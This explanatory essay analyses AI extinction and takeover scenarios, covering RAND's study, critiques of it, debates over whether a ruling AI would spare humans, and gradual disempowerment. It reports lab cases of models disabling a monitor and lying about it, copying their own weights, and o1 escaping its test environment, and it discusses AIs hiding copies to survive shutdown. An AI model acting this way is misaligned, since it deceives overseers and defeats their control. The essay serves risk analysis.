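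Even a refuge that an AI never found might prevent extinction without preventing permanent disempowerment, because its inhabitants might have to hide forever from the AI systems that ruled the world outside.

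## The RAND study: could an AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by its researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They examined three ways an AI might try to kill every human. They found no plausible way for the first to succeed, could not rule out the second, and judged the third a true extinction threat, though a very difficult one to carry out.

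In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The RAND team tried to work out whether an AI could kill everyone at all.

The RAND team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to wipe out. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but three unconvincing ones wouldn't prove it, because an AI might use a fourth method. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario with a real but uncertain chance of killing everyone wouldn't be enough. The claim that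 no defence would conclusively save humanity from AI would be hard to refute for the same reason.

The team counted only extinction as success, and asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. The full risk depends on both:

P(AI kills everyone) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

If an AI that tried to kill everyone had practically no chance of succeeding, its motives would hardly matter for extinction. If the chance were 20%, its motives would matter a great deal, because the risk would be 0.2% for an AI with a 1% chance of trying and 10% for one with a 50% chance. RAND put no number on either the chance of trying or the chance of succeeding, and Vermeer doubts that such forecasts help policymakers.

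### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate-altering chemicals

The table gives the team's verdicts, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the report.

| Threat | Verdict | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | The weapons cannot reach everyone |
| Pathogens | Possible, but the team could not say how likely | Some communities would isolate themselves |
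| Climate-altering chemicals | A true extinction threat | People could notice the production and stop it |

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. An AI that launched them all could not hit everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland. Targeting the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. This fits the earlier evidence that even a severe nuclear winter would probably leave many people alive.

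Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave far more survivors than the few thousand Vermeer thinks could revive the species. The team judged that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find and kill those people separately.

Even if an AI sped up ordinary climate change, people could still live somewhere, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

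The three verdicts depend less on how many people each threat would kill than on whether it would reach the last few survivors. Explosions happen in particular places, and a disease needs some contact between people to spread, but a change to the whole atmosphere would reach every group of survivors. Causing such a change would require industry on a scale that is hard to hide, which gives people a chance to prevent it.

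Judging each threat separately may make extinction look harder than it is. The team acknowledged that an adversary could combine methods, so that each had to kill only the people the others missed. Suppose three methods each spare 1% of the world's 8 billion people. If chance alone determines who escapes each one, about 8,000 people survive all three. If the same remote 1% escape every time, 80 million survive. The actual number would probably fall between these figures, because living remotely protects people from many dangers but not all.

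### The four capabilities

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to kill everyone, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them.

The first is the aim of causing extinction. Vermeer writes that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident, because each would require a long and deliberate effort. This raises the question of motive, which the team had set aside. The claim also applies only to the scenarios they studied. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which AI systems that already rule the world kill everyone without aiming to, by using living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

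An AI would also need to control key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. Third, it would need to be able to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to hide its plans until they could no longer stop it. Finally, it would have to survive and keep working without humans to maintain it.

The four capabilities needed for extinction are not independent, so an AI is more likely to have all four than it would be if they were. For example, an AI that was good at persuasion could persuade people to give it control of physical systems and to build the machines that would replace them. If each capability had a 30% chance of arising, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be 0.8%. If the first had a 30% chance and each of the others an 80% chance given those before it, the chance of all four would be about 15%.

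People could also supply what an AI lacks. In an October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence as the properties that would let an AI cause a catastrophe on its own. Unlike RAND, they say the properties on their list are not requirements, since a system with little autonomy could still help a person who wanted to do harm. A group that wanted everyone dead could provide the aim and the access. The group would still need a way to kill the remaining survivors after most of its own members had died.

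Sienicki and Sienicki don't repeat RAND's calculations or estimate the probability of extinction, but they agree that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence. For example, an AI that does brilliantly on reasoning tests has not shown that it could run a power grid or find a hidden village.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described early signs of some of these abilities in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In one study, a model copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they often failed at long tasks.

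AI has advanced quickly since then. According to the report, the length of task an AI agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between February and December 2026. This progress is mostly evidence about planning and deception. It is weaker evidence about the fourth capability, which depends on mines, factories and robots as well as software.

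### Finishing off the survivors

An AI could rely on people to help it prepare a first attack, whether or not they understood what they were doing. After a successful attack, most of those people would be dead. The RAND team pointed out that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died. To kill everyone, the AI would still have to find the isolated communities that had survived, and if it needed people's help to do that, the first attack would have left it without the means.

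*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. It might survive in one region with fewer. For example, an AI with a few solar-powered data centres could keep running for years after a collapse, but without factories it could not replace broken chips or build more robots to search for people.

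A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI begins by finding and destroying each refuge at a rate λ of 10% a year, and that its ability to search declines at a rate δ as its machines break down. Added up over all future years, the danger to each refuge is λ/δ. If there are N refuges at the start, the expected number that the AI never finds is

N × e^(−λ/δ)

| Yearly decline in the AI's ability to search | Refuges never found, out of 100 |
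|---|---|
| 20% | 61 |
| 10% | 37 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 2% | Fewer than 1 |
| None | 0 |

The rates are invented, and some refuges would fail for other reasons. But an AI that cannot replace its machines may never find everyone, however patient it is. One that can maintain itself indefinitely would eventually find every refuge if people stayed hidden and it never stopped searching. So the fourth capability matters most for the last survivors, even though the other three might be enough for an attack that killed billions.

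An AI could avoid the problem by waiting. In the story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, two AI systems take power with the support of a large minority of people, and a world war follows. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule while the systems secretly build enough robots to run an economy without humans. The systems kill everyone only after that, so they don't have to finish the killing before their own infrastructure fails.

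That plan would take time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers how AI systems might build an industry in space that runs mostly without people. It projects that self-sufficiency would come in stages over several decades or a century, and that the machines would depend on Earth's economy for precision parts and specialized tools for most of that time. A robot economy on Earth might develop faster, because the mines, power stations and factories already exist. But its factories, too, would be self-sufficient only if other machines could make all of their spare parts.

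### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory answered the study a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argued that RAND had tested the wrong plan. Someone who wants power over a population usually shows enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and rarely begins by killing everyone. An AI could do the same, and could also manipulate the media or pay people to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

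The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000. To cause extinction, RAND's hypothetical disease would have to kill more than 9,999 in 10,000.

The Observatory is right that the difficulty of killing everyone in a single attack is weak evidence about the danger from an AI that already rules. A ruler can disarm people, register them, move them and decide who gets food. The Observatory is also right that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods in the study. However, it describes RAND as finding all three highly unlikely to kill everyone, when RAND did not reach that conclusion about climate-altering chemicals.

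The two sides disagree less than the tone of the reply suggests. An AI would need RAND's fourth capability to wage a long campaign against the survivors, because it could not carry out a plan "over any timespan" if its data centres shut down when the engineers died. The Observatory assumes that the AI could either do without people or keep enough of them working for it.

It also assumes that an AI could take control. Rotterdam is weak evidence for that, because the German army had already invaded and everyone knew that it could bomb other cities. It is also weak evidence that control would last, because the Dutch government carried on from London and Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945. By then the occupiers had murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, while thousands of others had survived in hiding. Control made mass murder far easier, but some of the intended victims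 outlived the occupation, partly because help came from outside, and no outside army could come if an AI ruled everywhere.

Some readers of the reply made a similar criticism. One said that the Observatory had unfairly changed the criteria, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that might cause extinction. Another wanted a concrete example of how an AI would cause extinction. A third commenter answered that a ruler can make part of the population kill the rest, as in past genocides, and that an AI in control would have billions of years to act.

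Those billions of years matter only if people never regain control. Suppose that in each year there is a probability k that the AI kills everyone and a probability r that people take power back. The chance that extinction comes first is

k / (k + r)

If k is 1% and r is 4%, the chance is 20%. If k stays at 1% and r is zero, extinction is certain in the long run. If the AI never has a reason to kill everyone, k is zero and the chance of extinction stays at zero however much time passes. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a forecast probability of avoiding extinction means little without a time period, because surviving the next ten years is different from surviving for good.

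So the Observatory shows that RAND's three scenarios are a poor measure of the total risk, but it doesn't show that the total is high. That would require separate arguments that an AI could seize power, hold it and want people dead.

### Hazards and adversaries

An adversary can see who survived and try again, unlike an eruption or a natural epidemic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses much the same distinction to plan for emergencies. If several AI systems accidentally drive one another into a runaway spiral, people can stop it by disconnecting them, but an AI working against its operators might respond by hiding copies of itself and restarting when people reconnect their computers.

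Most of the evidence that humans are hard to wipe out concerns hazards. Some of it still applies to an adversary.

| Evidence | Against a single hazard | Against an AI adversary |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred people can restart a population | Applies | Applies once the AI stops attacking them |
| Survivors of a collapse can feed themselves | Applies in most cases | Applies if the AI leaves farms and fisheries alone |
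| Scattered groups face separate dangers | Mostly applies | Fails, because one attacker can go after them all |
| People in refuges can outlast the danger | Applies if supplies last | Applies if the AI breaks down or gives up first |
| Humans have survived 200,000 years of natural disasters | Applies to natural hazards | Hardly applies |

The biology carries over best to the AI case because it doesn't depend on how everyone else died, but we can no longer assume that the survivors will be left in peace.

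An AI without RAND's fourth capability, the ability to maintain itself, would be an adversary only until its machines failed. The survivors would then face hunger, disease and bad weather, as they would after any other collapse, and the evidence from those cases would apply again. The worst case is an adversary that can maintain itself, because survivors might never be able to come out of hiding safely.

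In one respect, a hostile AI would be easier to deal with than a hazard such as a volcano, because it would need networks, data centres and power stations that people could shut down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that the most drastic shutdowns would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions. Many people might die, but the species could survive without electricity, as it did for nearly all of its history.

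### What RAND recommended

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet most, and improving surveillance for pandemics. He also recommends AI safety research, even to people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because it would also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

The first three measures would help against an AI, a government or a terrorist group. They would make it harder for an AI to take control of the physical systems in RAND's scenarios, but would do less against an AI that gained power in another way, such as by making governments depend on it. Ensuring that people can always physically cut the power to data centres and robots would match the fourth capability more closely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes shutdown controls of this kind for energy infrastructure.

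Vermeer rejects stopping AI development as a precaution, and the Observatory criticizes him for it. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits, and that nobody should give up those benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. But someone could value the benefits highly and still favour a delay, either because most of them would still come later or because the chance of extinction was too high. Weighing the benefits against the risk of extinction requires at least a rough estimate of that risk, which the RAND team chose not to make.

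## Would an AI that had taken power kill everyone?

RAND's researchers thought killing everyone would be very difficult for an AI, but misaligned AI systems that had already seized effectively all power would have more time and better tools than the AI the researchers imagined. Having these advantages would not mean that the systems would choose to kill everyone.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in September 2025 that human extinction would be about 25% likely after an AI takeover, and that about half of all living people would die on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that the AI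 kills everyone. They don't claim to be certain, and compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

Both sides agree that an AI would kill everyone if it had no concern for people and no outside reason to spare them. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care at all and how much a little concern would help.

Greenblatt's figures depend on an unusual definition of "death". He counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, changes them so much that they become very different people. He doesn't count them as dead if they agree to *uploading*, which means scanning a brain and running it as software. He defines extinction as a takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He would therefore call it extinction if an AI rewired everyone's brain to adore it, even though their bodies survived, but not if everyone chose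 to be uploaded and no human bodies were left.

### Killing for power, by accident or on purpose

An AI might kill people to make a takeover more likely to succeed or power easier to keep. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would have more reason to do this, because it would be less sure of winning otherwise. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. If there were many rogue AI systems, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic. However, an AI might need human allies for a while, and it could lose their help if it killed people on a large scale.

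Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), adds that people who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another to compete with it. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them. A commenter replied that even several AI guards for each person would not take much more energy than keeping that person alive. This is a good reply for an AI that already has a large robot workforce, but not for one that has only just taken power.

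This motive also weakens as the death toll rises, because a few thousand hunter-gatherers could not build a superintelligence.

Industrial growth is more dangerous to the last survivors. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible could kill everyone without intending to, by boiling the oceans, stripping the Earth of living things for energy and materials, or taking the whole planet apart.

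Finally, an AI might want to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them. Humans feature prominently in an AI's training data, so training might leave it with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that thought about its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans alive at the time. He also mentions that an AI might harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them.

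### The argument from cheapness

The main reason to expect survivors is that a powerful AI would give up almost nothing by keeping people alive. It could build up its industry at full speed until it could make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

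A delay would lose the AI some resources because the expansion of the universe gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach. But this takes billions of years, and one billion years contains 12 billion months. Greenblatt therefore estimates that by keeping people alive, the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would require more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might require about a trillionth.

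Let c be the share of its resources that an AI would give up by sparing people, V the value it places on all those resources, and v the value it places on keeping people alive. It spares them if

v > c × V

If c is one billionth, people need to matter only a billionth as much to the AI as everything else it could do.

However, the reachable universe contains billions of galaxies, so a billionth of it is at least one galaxy, with perhaps 100 billion stars. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars, so it would give up the Sun to save them, but not a galaxy.

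The argument works for an AI that would set aside a tiny share of its resources for people, however much it had. It may fail for an AI that would give up only a fixed amount to spare them. Many humans would refuse to wipe out an inhabited planet for any number of extra stars, so minds without such a limit are at least possible.

Greenblatt lists several other cases in which slight concern would not be enough, including that of an impatient AI. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce that value by about 1 part in 1,200, which is over 800,000 times a billionth. But an AI this impatient would also gain less from a slow takeover, and might prefer to make a deal with people.

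A race between AI systems could have the same effect. If each one doubled its industry every month, a system that paused for a month to protect people would end up half the size of its rivals. They could all agree to pause, and the group would lose almost nothing, but they might fail to coordinate. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks it would be easier for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage than Christiano believes.

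An AI might also have a weak preference for sparing people but fail to act on that preference. Humans and their organizations are bad at acting on very minor priorities, even those that require few resources, because arranging each one takes some effort. Greenblatt thinks this failure is possible but unlikely for an AI capable of managing a huge industrial expansion.

### How the estimate adds up

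Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%. He gives a 20% chance that one of the exceptions would make a slight motive insufficient, which leaves 80%. So the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%

He then allows for perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people. This would overcome most of the exceptions, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. The AI might also not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

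| Cause of death | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| **Total** | | **24%, or about 25%** |

Adding the three extinction figures slightly overstates the total risk, because extinction can happen only once. If the causes are independent, the total is about 22%, which differs little from the simple sum given how rough these numbers are.

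If there is no extinction, which has a 75% chance, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

or about half. This does not mean that about 4 billion deaths is the most likely outcome. The average combines a one in four chance that all 8 billion people die with a wide range of other outcomes, some of which leave almost everyone alive.

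The parts of this estimate have very different levels of support.

| Part of the estimate | Support |
|---|---|
| An AI with no reason to spare people would kill them | Argued, and accepted by Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Sparing people costs under a billionth of later resources | Argued, though the length of the delay is a rough estimate |
| Impatience, races or neglect could defeat a slight motive | Argued, but the 20% is a guess |
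| An AI would have at least a slight motive | Reasons listed but not developed; the 85% is a guess |
| Of the 25% chance of very many deaths from industry, 15 points are extinction | A guess |
| Extinction risks of 4% and 5% from the other causes | Guesses |

The 85% figure matters most, but Greenblatt says he ran out of time to discuss his reasons for it in detail. He calls the whole piece low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put the same figure at 10–15% at most. The next table changes only that figure and leaves out the two later adjustments.

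| Chance that the AI cares at least slightly | Chance that it cares and this is enough | Chance that slight concern does not save people |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 15% | 12% | 88% |
| 5% | 4% | 96% |

Someone could therefore agree with Greenblatt about the cost of sparing people and about every exception, and still expect almost everyone to die.

His own figures have changed too. In a comment on Soares's post, he originally gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two in three chance that it would kill everyone. That made extinction about 33% likely given a takeover. He later cut the 50% figure to about 20%, so extinction could be no more likely than that. By September 2025 he had raised the figure to 25%.

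### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use up the Earth

According to MIRI's *The Problem*, MIRI's leaders would put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If extinction would come through a takeover, they must put both the chance of a takeover and the chance that it would kill everyone above 90%. On Greenblatt's numbers, extinction would be only 25% likely even if a takeover were certain.

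In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI would start on Earth. It could use the oceans to cool its computers and the planet's rock and metal to build probes for reaching other stars. Leaving the Earth alone would slow the AI down, which they think matters because galaxies are moving out of reach.

Even an AI that moved into space would probably want the Sun's energy. A common proposal for capturing it is a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors that surround a star. The Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but a complete swarm would leave it almost none. The AI could leave a gap, but collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so it would have to actively keep the gap aligned with the planet. It would also have to stop the collectors' heat from overheating the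 Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that keeping humans alive would take an AI relatively little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They answer that an AI would supply this power only if it preferred doing so to everything else it could do with it. Similarly, most people could easily feed sugar to the nearest anthill but don't.

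Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares sparing Earth its sunlight to giving away $77. That sum is the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, and Arnault won't give $77 to anyone who asks. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things, $77 at a time, he would be very unlikely to pay for any particular one.

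This is a good answer to people who think the size of the solar system makes the Earth safe. It is less effective against Greenblatt, who agrees an AI would need a motive. Also, people build AI systems, train them on human writing and reward them for treating users well, so a preference about humans is much more likely than one about some arbitrary arrangement of matter.

An AI with modest wants might leave the Sun alone, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect companies to stop at modest AI. He argues that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also points to a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. The test is evidence that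 training can make a model persist at an assigned task, but it is weaker evidence that a model would want unlimited resources, or would ignore what happened to people while it got them.

Being able to trade with an AI would not guarantee that people survive. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which trade cuts the work a rich country needs from 26 hours to 25, and a poor country's from 50 to 45. But the example assumes that both countries continue to exist. If the AI could get more from the land and sunlight that keep people alive by using them for something else, it would gain by taking them. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

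### Would slight concern protect the people now alive?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a takeover AI would have even the small motive that Greenblatt's argument needs. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they guess that AI systems won't adopt preferences just because those preferences appear in their training data. Humans do pick up odd concerns this way, but perhaps only because of peer pressure and our tribal past. They mostly expect that if a young AI did come to care about people, it would lose that concern as it reflected on its goals and modified itself.

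Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's slight concern for humans could easily go wrong. Many people who want to preserve nature would, if they could, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI might similarly want to preserve humanity, but only after changing it in a few ways. Or it might grant every wish that fit within a small budget until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it decided that all living things count nearly equally, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

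In his reply to Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he would count replacing people with improved imitations as killing them. So he and Greenblatt may disagree less about whether an AI would care about something like humans than about whether it would care about actual people.

Christiano's comment, which Soares was answering, argued from human behaviour. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies would spend far more on preserving the environment, on gods many of their members don't believe in, or on treating fictional characters well. He doesn't see how anyone can be confident that an AI with similarly messy preferences would not spend a trillionth of its resources on the civilization that created it. But he adds that if sparing people takes so few resources, even a slight wish to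 turn the Earth into a data centre could be enough for an AI to kill them.

Another commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, and might not think them a good use of matter, but it would leave them alone because they were there first. It would do the same for a civilization of octopuses. This is the best answer to the worry about edited humans, because altering people against their will would cross the same boundary as killing them.

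However, a takeover is itself evidence about whether the AI cares about people. As the commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued, if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Suppose that half of all powerful AI systems care about people, and that these are half as likely to seize power as the rest. Then only a third of the systems that seize power care about people. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI that took over would care a lot about people. It is a weaker reason to doubt that it would care very slightly, because caring enough to give people a billionth of its resources would hardly stop an AI from taking the rest.

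Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with only slight concern for people would not give them a good future and would leave nobody alive. Their case for the first claim is stronger. In several of their own examples, people survive in a small world they do not control, which would be permanent disempowerment without extinction.

The AI might also keep people alive out of self-interest, because other civilizations could offer it something in return. It might meet aliens who care about humans, or expect to meet them and want something to trade. It might even make an *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some other civilization cares about species like ours, and that even a few such civilizations could be enough to motivate the AI.

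Soares agrees that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but most people would say those people had died. The commenter who gave 10–15% for any concern at all put most of it, 5–10%, on aliens, but objected that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular and not accept a trillion happy beings somewhere else as a substitute. Nobody has any evidence about what aliens want, so this is the most speculative part of the case for survival.

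### Extinct humans, great apes and conquered peoples

If our ancestors drove Neanderthals and other human species to extinction, they probably did it mostly by taking food and land. An AI's industrial growth could kill people in a similar way, without the AI wanting them dead. The extinctions are good evidence that indifference can kill, which neither side disputes. But early humans didn't know a species was disappearing and had little to spare for saving it, while an AI would know what it was doing and could easily spare the resources to stop.

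Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans have all survived human domination so far, although every species is endangered. People cleared their forests and hunted them, while far fewer paid to protect them. Mountain gorillas recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000. Slight concern was enough to save them, although it came late and they had no say in what happened to their forests. The apes also survived because humans were slow to spread and never needed every forest. An AI that covered the Earth with industry within a few years would leave much less time for concern to take effect.

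Farm animals fit Soares's view better. Soares argues that people keep cattle because they don't yet have a better way to get what cattle provide, and that cattle numbers might collapse once lab-grown meat is good enough. Horses have already declined this way. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses survived because some people like having them around, which is also consistent with Greenblatt's claim that a little concern can save a species after it stops being useful.

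Yudkowsky cites the European conquest of the Americas as a case in which the conquerors could often gain more by taking land than by trading with the people who lived on it. A commenter on Soares's post argued that rivalry among AI systems might not protect humans, because the colonial powers constantly fought one another and still subdued everyone else. The Indigenous population of the Americas may have fallen by 90% within about 150 years, mostly because of disease. Some peoples disappeared completely, but the Indigenous population has tens of millions of living descendants, and for many the lasting loss was of land and self-government.

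An AI might lack the reasons human conquerors had for leaving survivors. Conquerors wanted workers, taxpayers and allies, and they had children with the people they conquered. They also could not reach everyone. An AI with enough robots would need no workers and could search almost anywhere, so people's survival would depend much more on whether it cared about them.

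## Losing control gradually, and what would make the loss permanent

People could also lose control of the world without any AI system seizing it. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition might be enough to cause this. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, companies and governments that keep relying on people will fall behind those that use AI instead.

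### Why societies need people

Modern societies serve people fairly well partly because people pressure them to, by voting, striking and boycotting companies. Economies, cultures and states also need people to function. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this need may protect people even more than votes do, and that we easily overlook it because it has always existed.

Workers spend their wages, so companies make what people want to buy. In the United States, pay for work equals about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, most people would lose their income, and with it their influence over what the economy produces. The warning might come late, because in one simplified model wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

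Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. AI systems that write and recommend most of what people read could keep spreading such a belief however much harm it did.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

People might hope to use one of these systems to repair another, but each repair would make them rely more on a system they are also losing control of. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. If it regulated AI-made media to protect culture, it would gain power over what citizens read about the government. Companies that profited from AI could also spend their profits lobbying against any limits.

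No AI system in this argument has to want power. Each one could do exactly what its owner asked.

### A state that can do without its citizens

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending. AI then makes the country much richer, but nearly all the new revenue comes from AI companies, and machines replace most soldiers and police.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
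| Revenue from people's work and spending | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from AI companies and other sources | 20 | 380 |
| Revenue lost if a strike halves what people contribute | 40% | 2.5% |
| Human share of the army and police | 100% | 5% |
| Force lost if half the human soldiers and police refuse orders | 50% | 2.5% |

Before AI, a government that lost 40% of its revenue to a strike and half of its army to a mutiny would have to negotiate or fall. After AI, it could ignore both. It might still treat people well, since it would have four times as much money, and elections might continue. But AI systems would advise politicians, draft the laws and carry them out, and the government would lose little by taking rights away.

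*Gradual Disempowerment* cites research showing that states can become less responsive to their citizens when they live on oil revenue and need less tax from them. However, Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969, so well-established institutions can survive large oil revenues. Norway also still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed none of these things from its people.

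### How people could die without anyone wanting it

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming.

Extinction could follow from disempowerment because people and machines would compete for land, energy and raw materials. A field might earn far more as a data centre or solar farm than as farmland. If a family spends 10% of its income on food, and food prices rise 20% a year relative to its income, the same food would cost its entire income after about 13 years, even though nobody had decided to starve the family.

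High prices alone would probably not cause extinction. Farmers who own their land can refuse to sell it, and people who grow their own food don't have to buy any. They would be safe as long as the law protected their property, and that would depend on whether the state still served them.

Damage to the environment is the greater danger to the last survivors, because an economy that can run without people can also run without clean air or a mild climate. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. In most of these cases, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

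That estimate is a personal judgment, but the scenario behind it avoids an obstacle that RAND's researchers identified. They expected the infrastructure AI depends on to shut down if enough people died. In Critch's scenario, industry can already run without people by the time they start dying, so their deaths wouldn't stop it.

### Unemployment and extinction

Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that people are wrong to treat unemployment and extinction from AI as separate worries. The usual argument for extinction risk assumes that companies will build AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into independent agents, and fail to give those agents the right goals. One such agent might kill everyone, but the agents could also defeat people in familiar ways, by taking their jobs, investing more cleverly, and being better at politics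 and persuasion.

On this view, unemployment is just the most visible sign of a general loss of power. Grace finds it implausible that people could be useless as workers and still do well in politics. She allows that people could lose their jobs but survive if AI cared about them in the right way, and that a very capable system could kill everyone before mass unemployment happened.

Retired people seem to be a counterexample, since they earn no wages and often have a lot of political influence. But the people who pay and protect them are often their own children, or expect to retire themselves. AI systems would have neither reason to support humans. Grace's argument is therefore a good reason to expect mass unemployment and a loss of power to happen together if AI has goals of its own, but it does less to explain why the loss would continue until nobody was left.

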